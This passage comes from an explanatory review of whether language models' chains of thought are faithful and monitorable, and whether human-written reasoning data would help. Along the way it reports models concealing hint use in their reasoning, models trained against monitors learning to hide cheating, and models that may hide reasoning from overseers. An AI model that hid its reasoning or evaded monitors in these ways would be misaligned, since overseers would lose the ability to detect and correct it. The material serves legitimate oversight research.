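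Jia and Mu see a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because the model ignores the text on easy questions and follows errors in it on hard ones before anyone can step in. Ignoring the text is the more serious problem, because when the model follows an error, a reader can at least find that error in the chain of thought.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning

A model's wording or punctuation might carry information that helps it answer but that readers can't see. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each chain of reasoning without giving it the question, then had the original model continue from the reworded text. A model passes this test if its answers don't change, and accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every question set.

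A pass shows that the benefit of the reasoning didn't come from its exact wording, but a model that ignores its chain of thought would also pass. The developer should therefore run this test only where the first two tests have found some dependence on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues compared overall accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out, and the chains of thought they tested were far shorter than those of a current reasoning model.

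Another test replaced the whole reasoning chain with a row of dots. If the model only needed the extra computing time that more tokens provide, the dots should have helped too, but they didn't raise accuracy on any of the question sets.

Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each chain of thought because the model almost always stated its answer near the end. Paraphrasing the whole chain would have revealed the answer.

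### Answers copied from the last line

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, May 2026) showed that a stated answer can badly distort tests that corrupt a finished chain and then ask for an answer. The experiments gave models GSM8K solutions that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. This suggests that most of the original drop came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the last reasoning steps.

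Garcia then varied the reasoning and the last line separately. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Both models did far better with bad reasoning and a correct last line than with good reasoning and a wrong last line. Still, correct reasoning steps sometimes led the models to the right answer despite a wrong last line. Larger models copied the last line less often. Given correct reasoning and a wrong last line, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1% of the time.

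These models were mostly reading finished solutions written by others. A model may rely on the steps while writing them but still copy the last line when reading them back. Garcia found signs of this, since fewer than 5% of answers were settled early when the models were writing. The finding is a reason to distrust tests that give models finished solutions to read, but it doesn't show that the models ignore their own reasoning.

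Copying an answer already stated in the reasoning affects the tests above to different degrees. Cutting off the last sentence often removes the stated answer, so part of the effect may come from losing that answer. The inserted-error tests are less affected because the model rewrites everything after the edit, leaving no old answer to copy. One of Jia and Mu's seven kinds of edit states a wrong answer outright, but its results were broadly similar to those of the other kinds.

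Garcia recommends three controls:

- Measure how often the model answers correctly from the question alone.
- Record where the chain states its answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

The line that replaces the deleted one also needs to be chosen carefully. When Garcia used a line about verifying the computation, Phi-3-mini answered with the wrong sign on 58 of 100 problems before any step had been corrupted.

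### Replacing a decisive step

The fourth test applies MIRI's editing test to a chain of thought. The developer picks a step that the rest of the reasoning relies on, writes a replacement that implies a different answer, works out that answer, and then swaps in the replacement.

In the problem about sharing 23 boxes of 12 pencils among 4 classes, the model might write "23 times 12 is 276". The developer changes 276 to 296, deletes everything after it and lets the model finish. If the model answers 74, its answer follows from the edit, because 296 divided by 4 is 74. If it answers 69, it has ignored the edit or corrected it. Any other number suggests that the edit changed the answer, but not because the model calculated with 296. Only answers of 74 count as evidence that the model used its written reasoning, so this test is stricter than inserting an error and checking whether the answer changes.

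The developer should repeat the test with a harmless edit in the same place, such as "12 times 23 is 276", to see how often the answer changes anyway. Including questions that leave a choice open, such as which of two sensible plans to follow, also helps, because changing the choice doesn't introduce a mistake that a careful model would correct.

If the answers often follow the step, they depend on what the step means. Like MIRI's test, this doesn't show how the model arrived at the step.

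More dependence on the rationale is not always better. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a way of choosing tokens that gives the rationale more influence over the answer. According to the paper, this can amplify mistakes when the rationale is wrong, and stronger dependence doesn't establish faithfulness.

Asking a model for more explanation doesn't seem to make its answers depend much more on its written reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each of its steps was necessary while judging the sentiment of 100 short texts. It wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the measured necessity of the steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Reviewers could easily be impressed by a dataset of such explanations even if the model's answers depend little on them.

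Training may work better than prompting. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) fine-tunes on rationales with correct answers, but also favours reasoning in which each step is predictable from the earlier steps it logically depends on, and not from unrelated earlier text. This makes the written steps depend on one another logically, but they may still not match the computation inside the model.

### Adding a hint to the question

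The last test changes the question instead of the reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added lines such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random. The developer runs each question with and without the hint and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The result is

admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint / all switched answers

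Merely mentioning the professor doesn't count. The chain of thought has to say that the hint affected the answer.

The best-known experiment is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. Rewarding correct answers had raised the rate of such mentions only modestly before it levelled off.

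Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The rate at which models admitted following a hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. When the hint appealed to consistency, models admitted following it only 35.5% of the time, so a single overall rate can hide a serious weakness.

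These rates depend partly on how the reasoning is classified. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledge hints significantly more often than other models. However, a difference between two studies could come partly from the classifier.

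A high admission rate shows that the model usually reveals the influence of planted hints, but it is weak evidence about whether the model reveals other influences. When the rate is low, the reasoning leaves out something important but may still help to produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this argument and proposes replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots in the cases that fail the hint test. If the answer changes, it depended on the chain, even though the chain never mentioned the hint.

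Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that in two models distilled from R1, reasoning that never mentioned the hint often moved the model step by step towards the hinted answer. In the reasoning models QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, confidence in the hinted answer was often high from the start and hardly changed, even when the reasoning explicitly mentioned the hint. A developer therefore needs the hint test as well as the editing tests. The hint test is particularly relevant after training on STaR's second attempts, which the model wrote after being given the right answer.

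### What the tests show about distilled models

Distilled models seem to rely on their reasoning more than most other models do. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked eight models for an answer before and after their chains of thought, on questions about common sense, logic and graduate-level science. The three models distilled from R1 changed their answers 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models often corrected an initial mistake.

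The comparison suggests that training on a teacher's text caused the difference, but it can't prove it. The distilled models were also much less certain before reasoning, so reasoning had more room to help. Their confidence often jumped at the final step, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues take to mean that the whole chain was necessary. But that step may only have stated the answer.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* instead examined whether a student model that writes correct rationales also gives correct answers. A program wrote a short rationale for each training question, naming its type and the facts needed to answer it. For another training set, the program chose the wrong type and the wrong facts but kept the right answer.

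| Question set | Student | Answers only | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

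Training on incorrect rationales gave better answers than training on correct ones in three of the six comparisons. One question was where else a man worked while he had a job at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A student model trained on incorrect rationales cited his work at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the fact it needed, then gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

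This result isn't very surprising, because a student trained only on wrong rationales paired with right answers reduces its loss by ignoring the rationales. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can produce a model whose answers don't depend on its written reasoning, but ordinary distillation pushes a student less strongly in that direction.

Students trained on correct rationales gave more worrying results. On 71.5% of the bAbI test questions, they wrote a flawed rationale and then gave the right answer. They gave a right answer after a correct rationale on only 22.6%. Puduppully and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between rationales and answers in their computer-generated word problems.

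*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* also concludes from a statistical test that correct rationales and correct answers are independent, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The test found no significant link, but that doesn't show that there is none, and it covered only the students trained on incorrect rationales. The study also didn't edit any rationales, so it measured whether rationales and answers were correct together, not whether the answers depended on the rationales.

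### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought that isn't fully faithful may still let an observer detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect that behaviour from the chain of thought, and it depends on the observer as well as the model.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) use two case studies to argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa.

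In the first test, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that correlated with identifying a flaw, then removed that pattern. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the step the model described in writing was also part of how it reached its verdict.

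Three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The graders saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict was right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Three different models wrote the analyses, and the graders labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate the space it needed. All three graders accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

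The second case study used hints from an authority. A monitor could identify which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. The monitor's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

Neither case study is strong by itself. The effect on the model's verdicts was only borderline significant, and judging a security analysis takes far more expertise than noticing that a model has mentioned a hint. But the cases do provide a plausible example of each property without the other, which is enough for the argument. Li, Ma and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to say which property they mean and what text the monitor saw. Each step in the argument should be labeled as supported,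 unsupported or assumed.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Fu, Li and colleagues did this in *Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026), after finding a problem with the usual way of measuring monitorability.

Suppose a hint favours option B. The model picks B with probability *p*₁ when it sees the hint and *p*₀ when it doesn't. A monitor that reads the reasoning reports the hint's influence in a share *T* of the cases where the model saw the hint and picked B. But the model would have picked B in some of those cases anyway. The quantity of interest is the monitor's causal recall, which is how often it detects the influence when the hint really changed the answer. With R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, Fu and colleagues prove that

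max(0, (*T* + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, *T*/R)

If the model picks B 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, R is two thirds. If the monitor reports an influence in half the cases, its causal recall could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Earlier work reported only the upper limit, which could make a monitor look much better than it was. The gap closes when the model never picks B without the hint, but more data doesn't necessarily close it.

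Fu and colleagues then trained models in three ways. In the simplest, a frozen copy of the model received extra instructions to describe how it used or rejected the information added to the question. A second model screened these rationales and made small repairs, and the trained model learned to write similar ones without the extra instructions. This is self-training with a different filter, which selects for disclosure as well as a sensible answer. Of the other two methods, one used reinforcement learning with rewards based on a monitor's judgements, and the other used feedback from an instructed copy on text written by the model in training.

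All three methods generally improved monitorability on 12 kinds of test, under both the upper and lower limits. In one exception, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic questions with answer hints rose by 12.5 points under the upper limit after one method but fell by 6.2 under the lower one, so it isn't clear whether monitorability improved.

A model trained this way might learn to mention every hint, whether or not it mattered. The scores partly guard against this by penalising false alarms in cases where the model saw the hint but didn't follow it. Fu and colleagues also note that rewarding a model based on a monitor's assessment of its reasoning can encourage the model to conceal its cheating. They don't claim that their training makes reasoning faithful.

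### The missing comparison of four training sets

None of these results shows which kind of training text leads to the most dependence. A fair test would fine-tune the same base model on four sets of rationales for the same questions:

| Training set | Source of the rationales |
|---|---|
| Human | People thinking aloud while they solve the questions |
| Self-generated | The base model, without hints |
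| Distilled | A stronger model |
| Rewritten | The self-generated rationales, which the base model rewords in the style of the human ones |

Existing studies each address part of this question, but perhaps none addresses all of it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether distilled models' answers depend on their written reasoning, but the released models they used differ in many other ways. Fan and colleagues compared self-generated and distilled text on accuracy and length. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer and compares the teacher's own reasoning with reasoning written in the style of the student's model family. It aims to produce text that works well as training data rather than a faithful record of the reasoning.

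The four sets should contain only questions that all four sources answered correctly, with rationales of similar length for each question. The developer should match lengths by choosing among several rationales, because cutting long ones short can teach a model to stop partway. The rationales should also state their answers in the same place and in the same words, or one model may learn to copy a final line while another doesn't.

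After training, each model writes its own reasoning for a new set of questions. An editor who doesn't know which model wrote it replaces a decisive step, and the model finishes from there. This tests each model as people would use it, but the four models will write different steps, so the edits will differ too. The developer should therefore also give all four models one shared set of edited rationales, though the text will be more familiar to some models than to others.

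Jia and Mu's results suggest that a model follows its written steps less on questions it finds easy. A training set that raises accuracy may therefore lower dependence on those steps just by making the questions easier for the model, which could distort the comparison. One remedy is to compare the models on questions that none of them can answer without a chain of thought.

Suppose that 130 of 200 answers follow the edited step after one kind of training and 110 of 200 after another. The rates are 65% and 55%, and the 95% interval for the difference is

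0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) = 0.10 ± 0.095

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 19.5 points, a range that barely excludes zero. Four training sets allow six pairwise comparisons, and after a standard correction for that number, the result would no longer be significant.

The calculation treats the two groups of 200 as separate, but a paired analysis would use the fact that both models answered the same questions. If the answers to 40 questions followed the edit only under the first kind of training and the answers to 20 only under the second, the interval would narrow to about 2.5 to 17.5 points. Without pairing, a developer would need roughly 370 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size in one planned comparison, and about 575 with the correction for six comparisons. The developer should also train each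 model several times with different random seeds, because these intervals cover only the choice of questions, and a single training run could produce a 10-point gap by chance.

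## Whether human authorship would make the reasoning more trustworthy

The case for paying human authors will rest mostly on argument until someone fine-tunes the same model separately on human, self-generated, distilled and rewritten rationales and compares the results. The main argument is the laundering objection to model-written text, which supports using human authors only if people's written reasoning is a better record of thinking than a model's.

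### The laundering objection, premise by premise

Written out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The source model, which writes the rationales, reaches its answers by a process that nobody can read, and its rationales may not reflect that process.
2. Filters and reviewers see only the text, so they can't pick out the rationales that do reflect the process.
3. Editing a rationale improves only the text.
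4. Fine-tuning teaches another model to write similar text.
5. So the trained model writes readable reasoning, with no guarantee that it reaches its answers that way.

A source model's rationale is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer, but this problem is easy to overstate because its extent can vary by question. The model may hardly use its rationale on an easy question and depend on it heavily on a hard one.

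The second premise is true of outcome filters and human reviewers, but a developer could also have a program apply the editing test to the source model before keeping a rationale. This would select rationales by the model's behaviour as well as by their text, within the limits of that test.

The third premise holds for the source model, since a rewriter who sees only the text can't add information about the computation behind it. But editing can change what the next model learns. For example, a model trained on the rewritten theatre-ticket rationale might learn the method that the source model never used.

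The fourth premise is hardly in dispute, and with it the conclusion follows, but the conclusion is only that the guarantee is missing. Claiming that the trained model's reasoning is false, or that the model computes its answers some other way, requires evidence from the trained model.

Reasoning that is readable but not guaranteed to be correct can still do harm. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe an experiment by their group in which people couldn't check a model's answers. Those who saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted the answers more whether or not they were right, and accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

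### Judging the trained model by its own answers

The best reply to the objection is that its first three premises concern the source model and its text, not the new model trained on that text. Whoever wrote the examples, the trained model's answers may or may not depend on the reasoning it writes. They could depend on it even if the source model's answers did not, just as a child can learn to use long division properly from a teacher who shows the steps but has memorised the answers.

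*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect some dependence on the text, whoever wrote it. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on the results for earlier ones, but within the network, information moves only up the stack. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write a token, which the program running it then feeds in at the bottom.

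Suppose a calculation needs 400 steps, each of which takes one layer and uses the result of the previous step. A model with 80 layers can do at most 80 of these steps in a row before it must write something down, so the calculation has to pass through the text at least four times.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The first claim follows from the design of the network. The second depends on the strong tendency to use words much as people do, which models get from pretraining on human language. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. It could also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations.

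*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that changes in rewards or model design could end this habit, and proposes two inexpensive measures for monitoring it, legibility and coverage. Coverage is how much of the reasoning behind an answer appears in the text. A developer can estimate both by prompting any capable language model.

This reply answers the objection that training on model-written text must produce a model with opaque reasoning. It doesn't restore the guarantee, since the developer now has to test the trained model to find out whether its reasoning is opaque. A model trained on human-written text would need the same tests, so the reply also removes much of the advantage of human authors.

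### How well people report their own reasons

People can also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many psychology experiments and added several new ones. In one of the new experiments, 52 passersby were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

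Another of their experiments was much like a hint test for people. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average rate at which students gave target words such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known brand or they liked the box.

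When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson allowed for the students who would have said "Tide" anyway:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / (target answers with the pair − target answers without it)

The ratio ranged from 0% to 244% across the eight target words. For some words nobody noticed a real influence, and for others far more people reported an influence than the word pair could have affected.

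Nisbett and Wilson think people often explain themselves using common theories about cause and effect. In a study that supports this, participants read about a job applicant, judged her in four ways, and said how much details such as her attractiveness had affected each judgement. Observers who saw only a brief description of these details guessed how they would affect the judgements. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

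| Judgement | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, for which their culture supplies a good theory, and the observers guessed just as accurately. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A monologue dataset would find it hard to meet this test, because its buyers would have to show that the writers knew more about their own thinking than a stranger could guess.

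The evidence has some weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. The hidden influence may also have been one cause among several, so a student who said they named Tide because it was a famous brand could have been partly right. A later reanalysis of the job-applicant study found signs that participants had some access to their own thinking.

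*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) gives a philosophical reply to sceptics of introspection, arguing that they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and settled on one pair, even if she doesn't know what made that pair seem better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because the overseer is often looking for unnoticed causes, such as the name on a job application.

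### Thinking aloud

Human monologue data is supposed to record thoughts during a task, while most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from questions people answered afterwards. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that this difference explains many of the failures. In their account, people who think aloud report what is in their short-term memory. If they are asked later, that information may be gone, so they have to infer an answer. Some questions can't be answered from memory at all, such as why a person behaved differently from people in another experimental group.

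Reports that people give at the time look much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people's reasons fitted what they had done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But sorting cards is much simpler than planning a story, and a stated rule can match a choice without having caused it.

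The two sides also interpret some of the same evidence differently. In an experiment by Norman Maier, people solved a problem by making a cord swing, after the experimenter gave them a hint. Under a third of them reported using the hint. Some had first seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one, which Nisbett and Wilson take as a sign that people were guessing. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention the hint. Those who didn't mention it remembered the solution as coming all at once, so there may have been no intermediate thought to report.

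Thinking aloud leaves things out too. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a record of it is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". People tend to skip steps that practice has made automatic, and moments when they recognise what to do, as chess grandmasters often recognise a move. They also say less when a task gets hard, which is when an overseer would most want to know what they were thinking.

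Written accounts of thinking may be less trustworthy than spoken ones. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of creative tasks in which people who wrote their ideas down produced a different number and kind of ideas than people who said them aloud, apparently because writing led them to judge and censor themselves. They also say that asking for particular kinds of thought can change the thinking itself. The categories of thought that MIRI asked for may have made its authors better dungeon masters, but the authors would have had some of those thoughts only because the assignment asked for them.

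MIRI's longer sample avoided part of this problem because its two authors took turns. One wrote a thought and the other wrote the next passage, so the first author's thinking could affect the passage only through the text. The passage therefore depended on the written thought, even if the first author had poor insight into their own mind. But the second author also had thoughts while writing the passage, and nobody recorded those.

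### Why imitating the text need not copy the process

Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This is a true report of an intermediate result, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. Ericsson and Simon agree that intermediate results are among the things people can report. A model trained on human monologues is given a series of such results and has to learn its own way of getting from one to the next.

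Fine-tuning gives it no instructions about how to do this. If *p* is the distribution of text that people write and P is the model's distribution, the average log loss is

E[−log P] = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ P)

The first term, H(*p*), measures how unpredictable the human text is, and training can't change it. The second is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they match. Neither term depends on how the model computes its probabilities. Two models that give every token the same probability have the same loss, even if one works through the steps and the other finds the answer first and then writes steps that lead to it.

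The same is true of text from any source, including a computer program. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments from their group's paper *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which small Transformers learned to find paths through mazes. The training text contained records of searches by A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* follows exact rules, so a program could check whether the search the model wrote was valid and led to the path the model gave.

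Valid searches and correct paths were only loosely related, especially on mazes unlike those in training. When the researchers paired training mazes with search records from different mazes, the models found paths about as well as before, or better. Performance dipped only when the training set mixed correct and mismatched records. Further reinforcement learning improved the answers but didn't necessarily make the searches more valid.

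In a related test, a model trained on complicated mazes had to cross an open space with no walls. A\* would need very little searching, but the model often wrote an extremely long search and in many cases reached its length limit before finishing. It had learned to imitate the appearance of A\* output without learning the algorithm. These experiments used small models on an artificial task, so a large model might still learn a process from text. But they show that training on a complete and accurate record of a process doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it, and a human monologue is a much less complete record than an A\* log.

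Training texts can still differ in how much a model benefits from using the steps. Let *x* be a question, *r* the rationale and *a* the answer. As with MIRI's thoughts and stories, the conditional mutual information I(*a*; *r* | *x*) limits how much the rationale can help the model predict the answer. This quantity can't exceed H(*a* | *x*), the uncertainty about the answer given the question.

Suppose that people sharing out the 23 boxes of pencils get 69 four times in five, and that the rest all make the same slip and get 74. The answer carries about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, which a model can remove by reading the rationale to see whether the slip occurred. If an outcome filter discards every 74, no uncertainty remains, and a model that can work out 69 from the question gains nothing from the steps, though a weaker model would still need them.

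A developer who buys human monologues and keeps only those with correct answers may throw away some of the best examples of answers that depend on the reasoning. The same applies to model-generated text, so the benefit comes from keeping the mistakes, not from human authorship. This argument is based on the mathematics of training, not on measured results. Keeping wrong answers can also reduce accuracy, as it did on the Countdown number puzzles.

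### Soares, Kambhampati and Korbak on readable reasoning

In the same announcement that offered to buy human thoughts, Nate Soares expressed doubts about plans to inspect an AI's thoughts for early signs of deception and plans to train them against those of real people. He mentioned "a variety of reasons" but didn't list them, so the announcement is evidence of his opinion but doesn't give an argument that others can check. Still, he was announcing the best-known attempt to buy human reasoning, and he didn't expect human authorship to solve the problem.

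Kambhampati and colleagues argue that users shouldn't treat a model's intermediate text as reasoning. They accept that the text may sometimes make sense to people, but think this could be a coincidence that comes from similar passages in the training data. In their view, the text may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. Such an addition doesn't have to be readable, they argue, since strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training. They therefore want developers to stop making the text look human and to have users or outside programs check the final answers instead.

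One of the paper's examples is weaker than it suggests. DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of the base model on a rewritten version of R1-Zero's own text, and the final comparison between R1 and R1-Zero was mixed. The paper instead says that DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero on reasoning "generated by humans" and that accuracy got worse. The paper's main advice is sound for problems with checkable answers, such as mazes and mathematics. It is much less useful for finding out why a model did something, since a rejected job application doesn't reveal whether the applicant's name played a part.

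Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, think reading a model's chain of thought is useful but may not stay useful. Models that misbehave have often written their intentions there, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor can catch this without a full account of how the model works. But the group warns that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, and that more capable models may learn to hide what they are doing. This fits Duncker's rule for human reports, since the text is more useful for what it reveals than for what it leaves out.

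Kambhampati and colleagues say it is unwise to depend on a model's reasoning text in safety-critical work until better evidence links the text to the model's computation. Korbak and colleagues propose using the text only as one safeguard among several, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether developers should give anything up to keep it readable.

Korbak and colleagues note that earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, and that a shift to rewarding right answers may let models drift away from readable English. That is a reason to keep human text in training. But they also warn that making the reasoning follow a certain style may cause it to reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Fine-tuning on carefully written monologues could have this effect. A paid author is unlikely to write "Let's hack", so the model may learn to leave such thoughts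 out of its reasoning, whether or not it acts on them.

### What human authors can still add

The most appealing reason to use human authors is that they think in concepts other people share. For example, anyone who has had a cautious friend understands "Lior will worry about the building." But models have already learned many of these concepts from human text in pretraining, and nobody has measured how much a few million more words would add.

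Human text also hasn't been repeatedly selected for whatever helps a model succeed. Some measurements support the concern about such selection, since models rewarded for right answers can drift away from ordinary language. The claim that human monologues would prevent this drift is only an argument, however, and human-style examples were not enough to keep the language of DeepSeek's small test model consistent.

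The third advantage, and the best supported, is that human-written text has no teacher model to pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning. People can still pass on their prejudices through what they say, and a model that filters or scores their work could reintroduce hidden traits. Nobody seems to have compared hidden traits in models trained on human monologues with those in models trained on model-written ones.

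All three advantages depend on people writing the text themselves, which is now harder to ensure. A model can write one of MIRI's $10 steps for less than a cent, so a paid author has an incentive to use one and edit the output. An honest author may also use one to fix grammar or suggest the next idea. A dataset labelled as human-written could then contain a model's habits and possibly its hidden traits, with no record of which model it was.

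A developer who needs human text should therefore watch how people produce it and not just ask them to promise not to use a model. Recording people as they think aloud in a supervised session, for example, would make model assistance harder to hide, and Ericsson and Simon's evidence suggests that speech is less censored than writing. The developer should keep the recordings, because a transcriber or speech-recognition program may remove the hesitations and false starts that made the monologue worth collecting.
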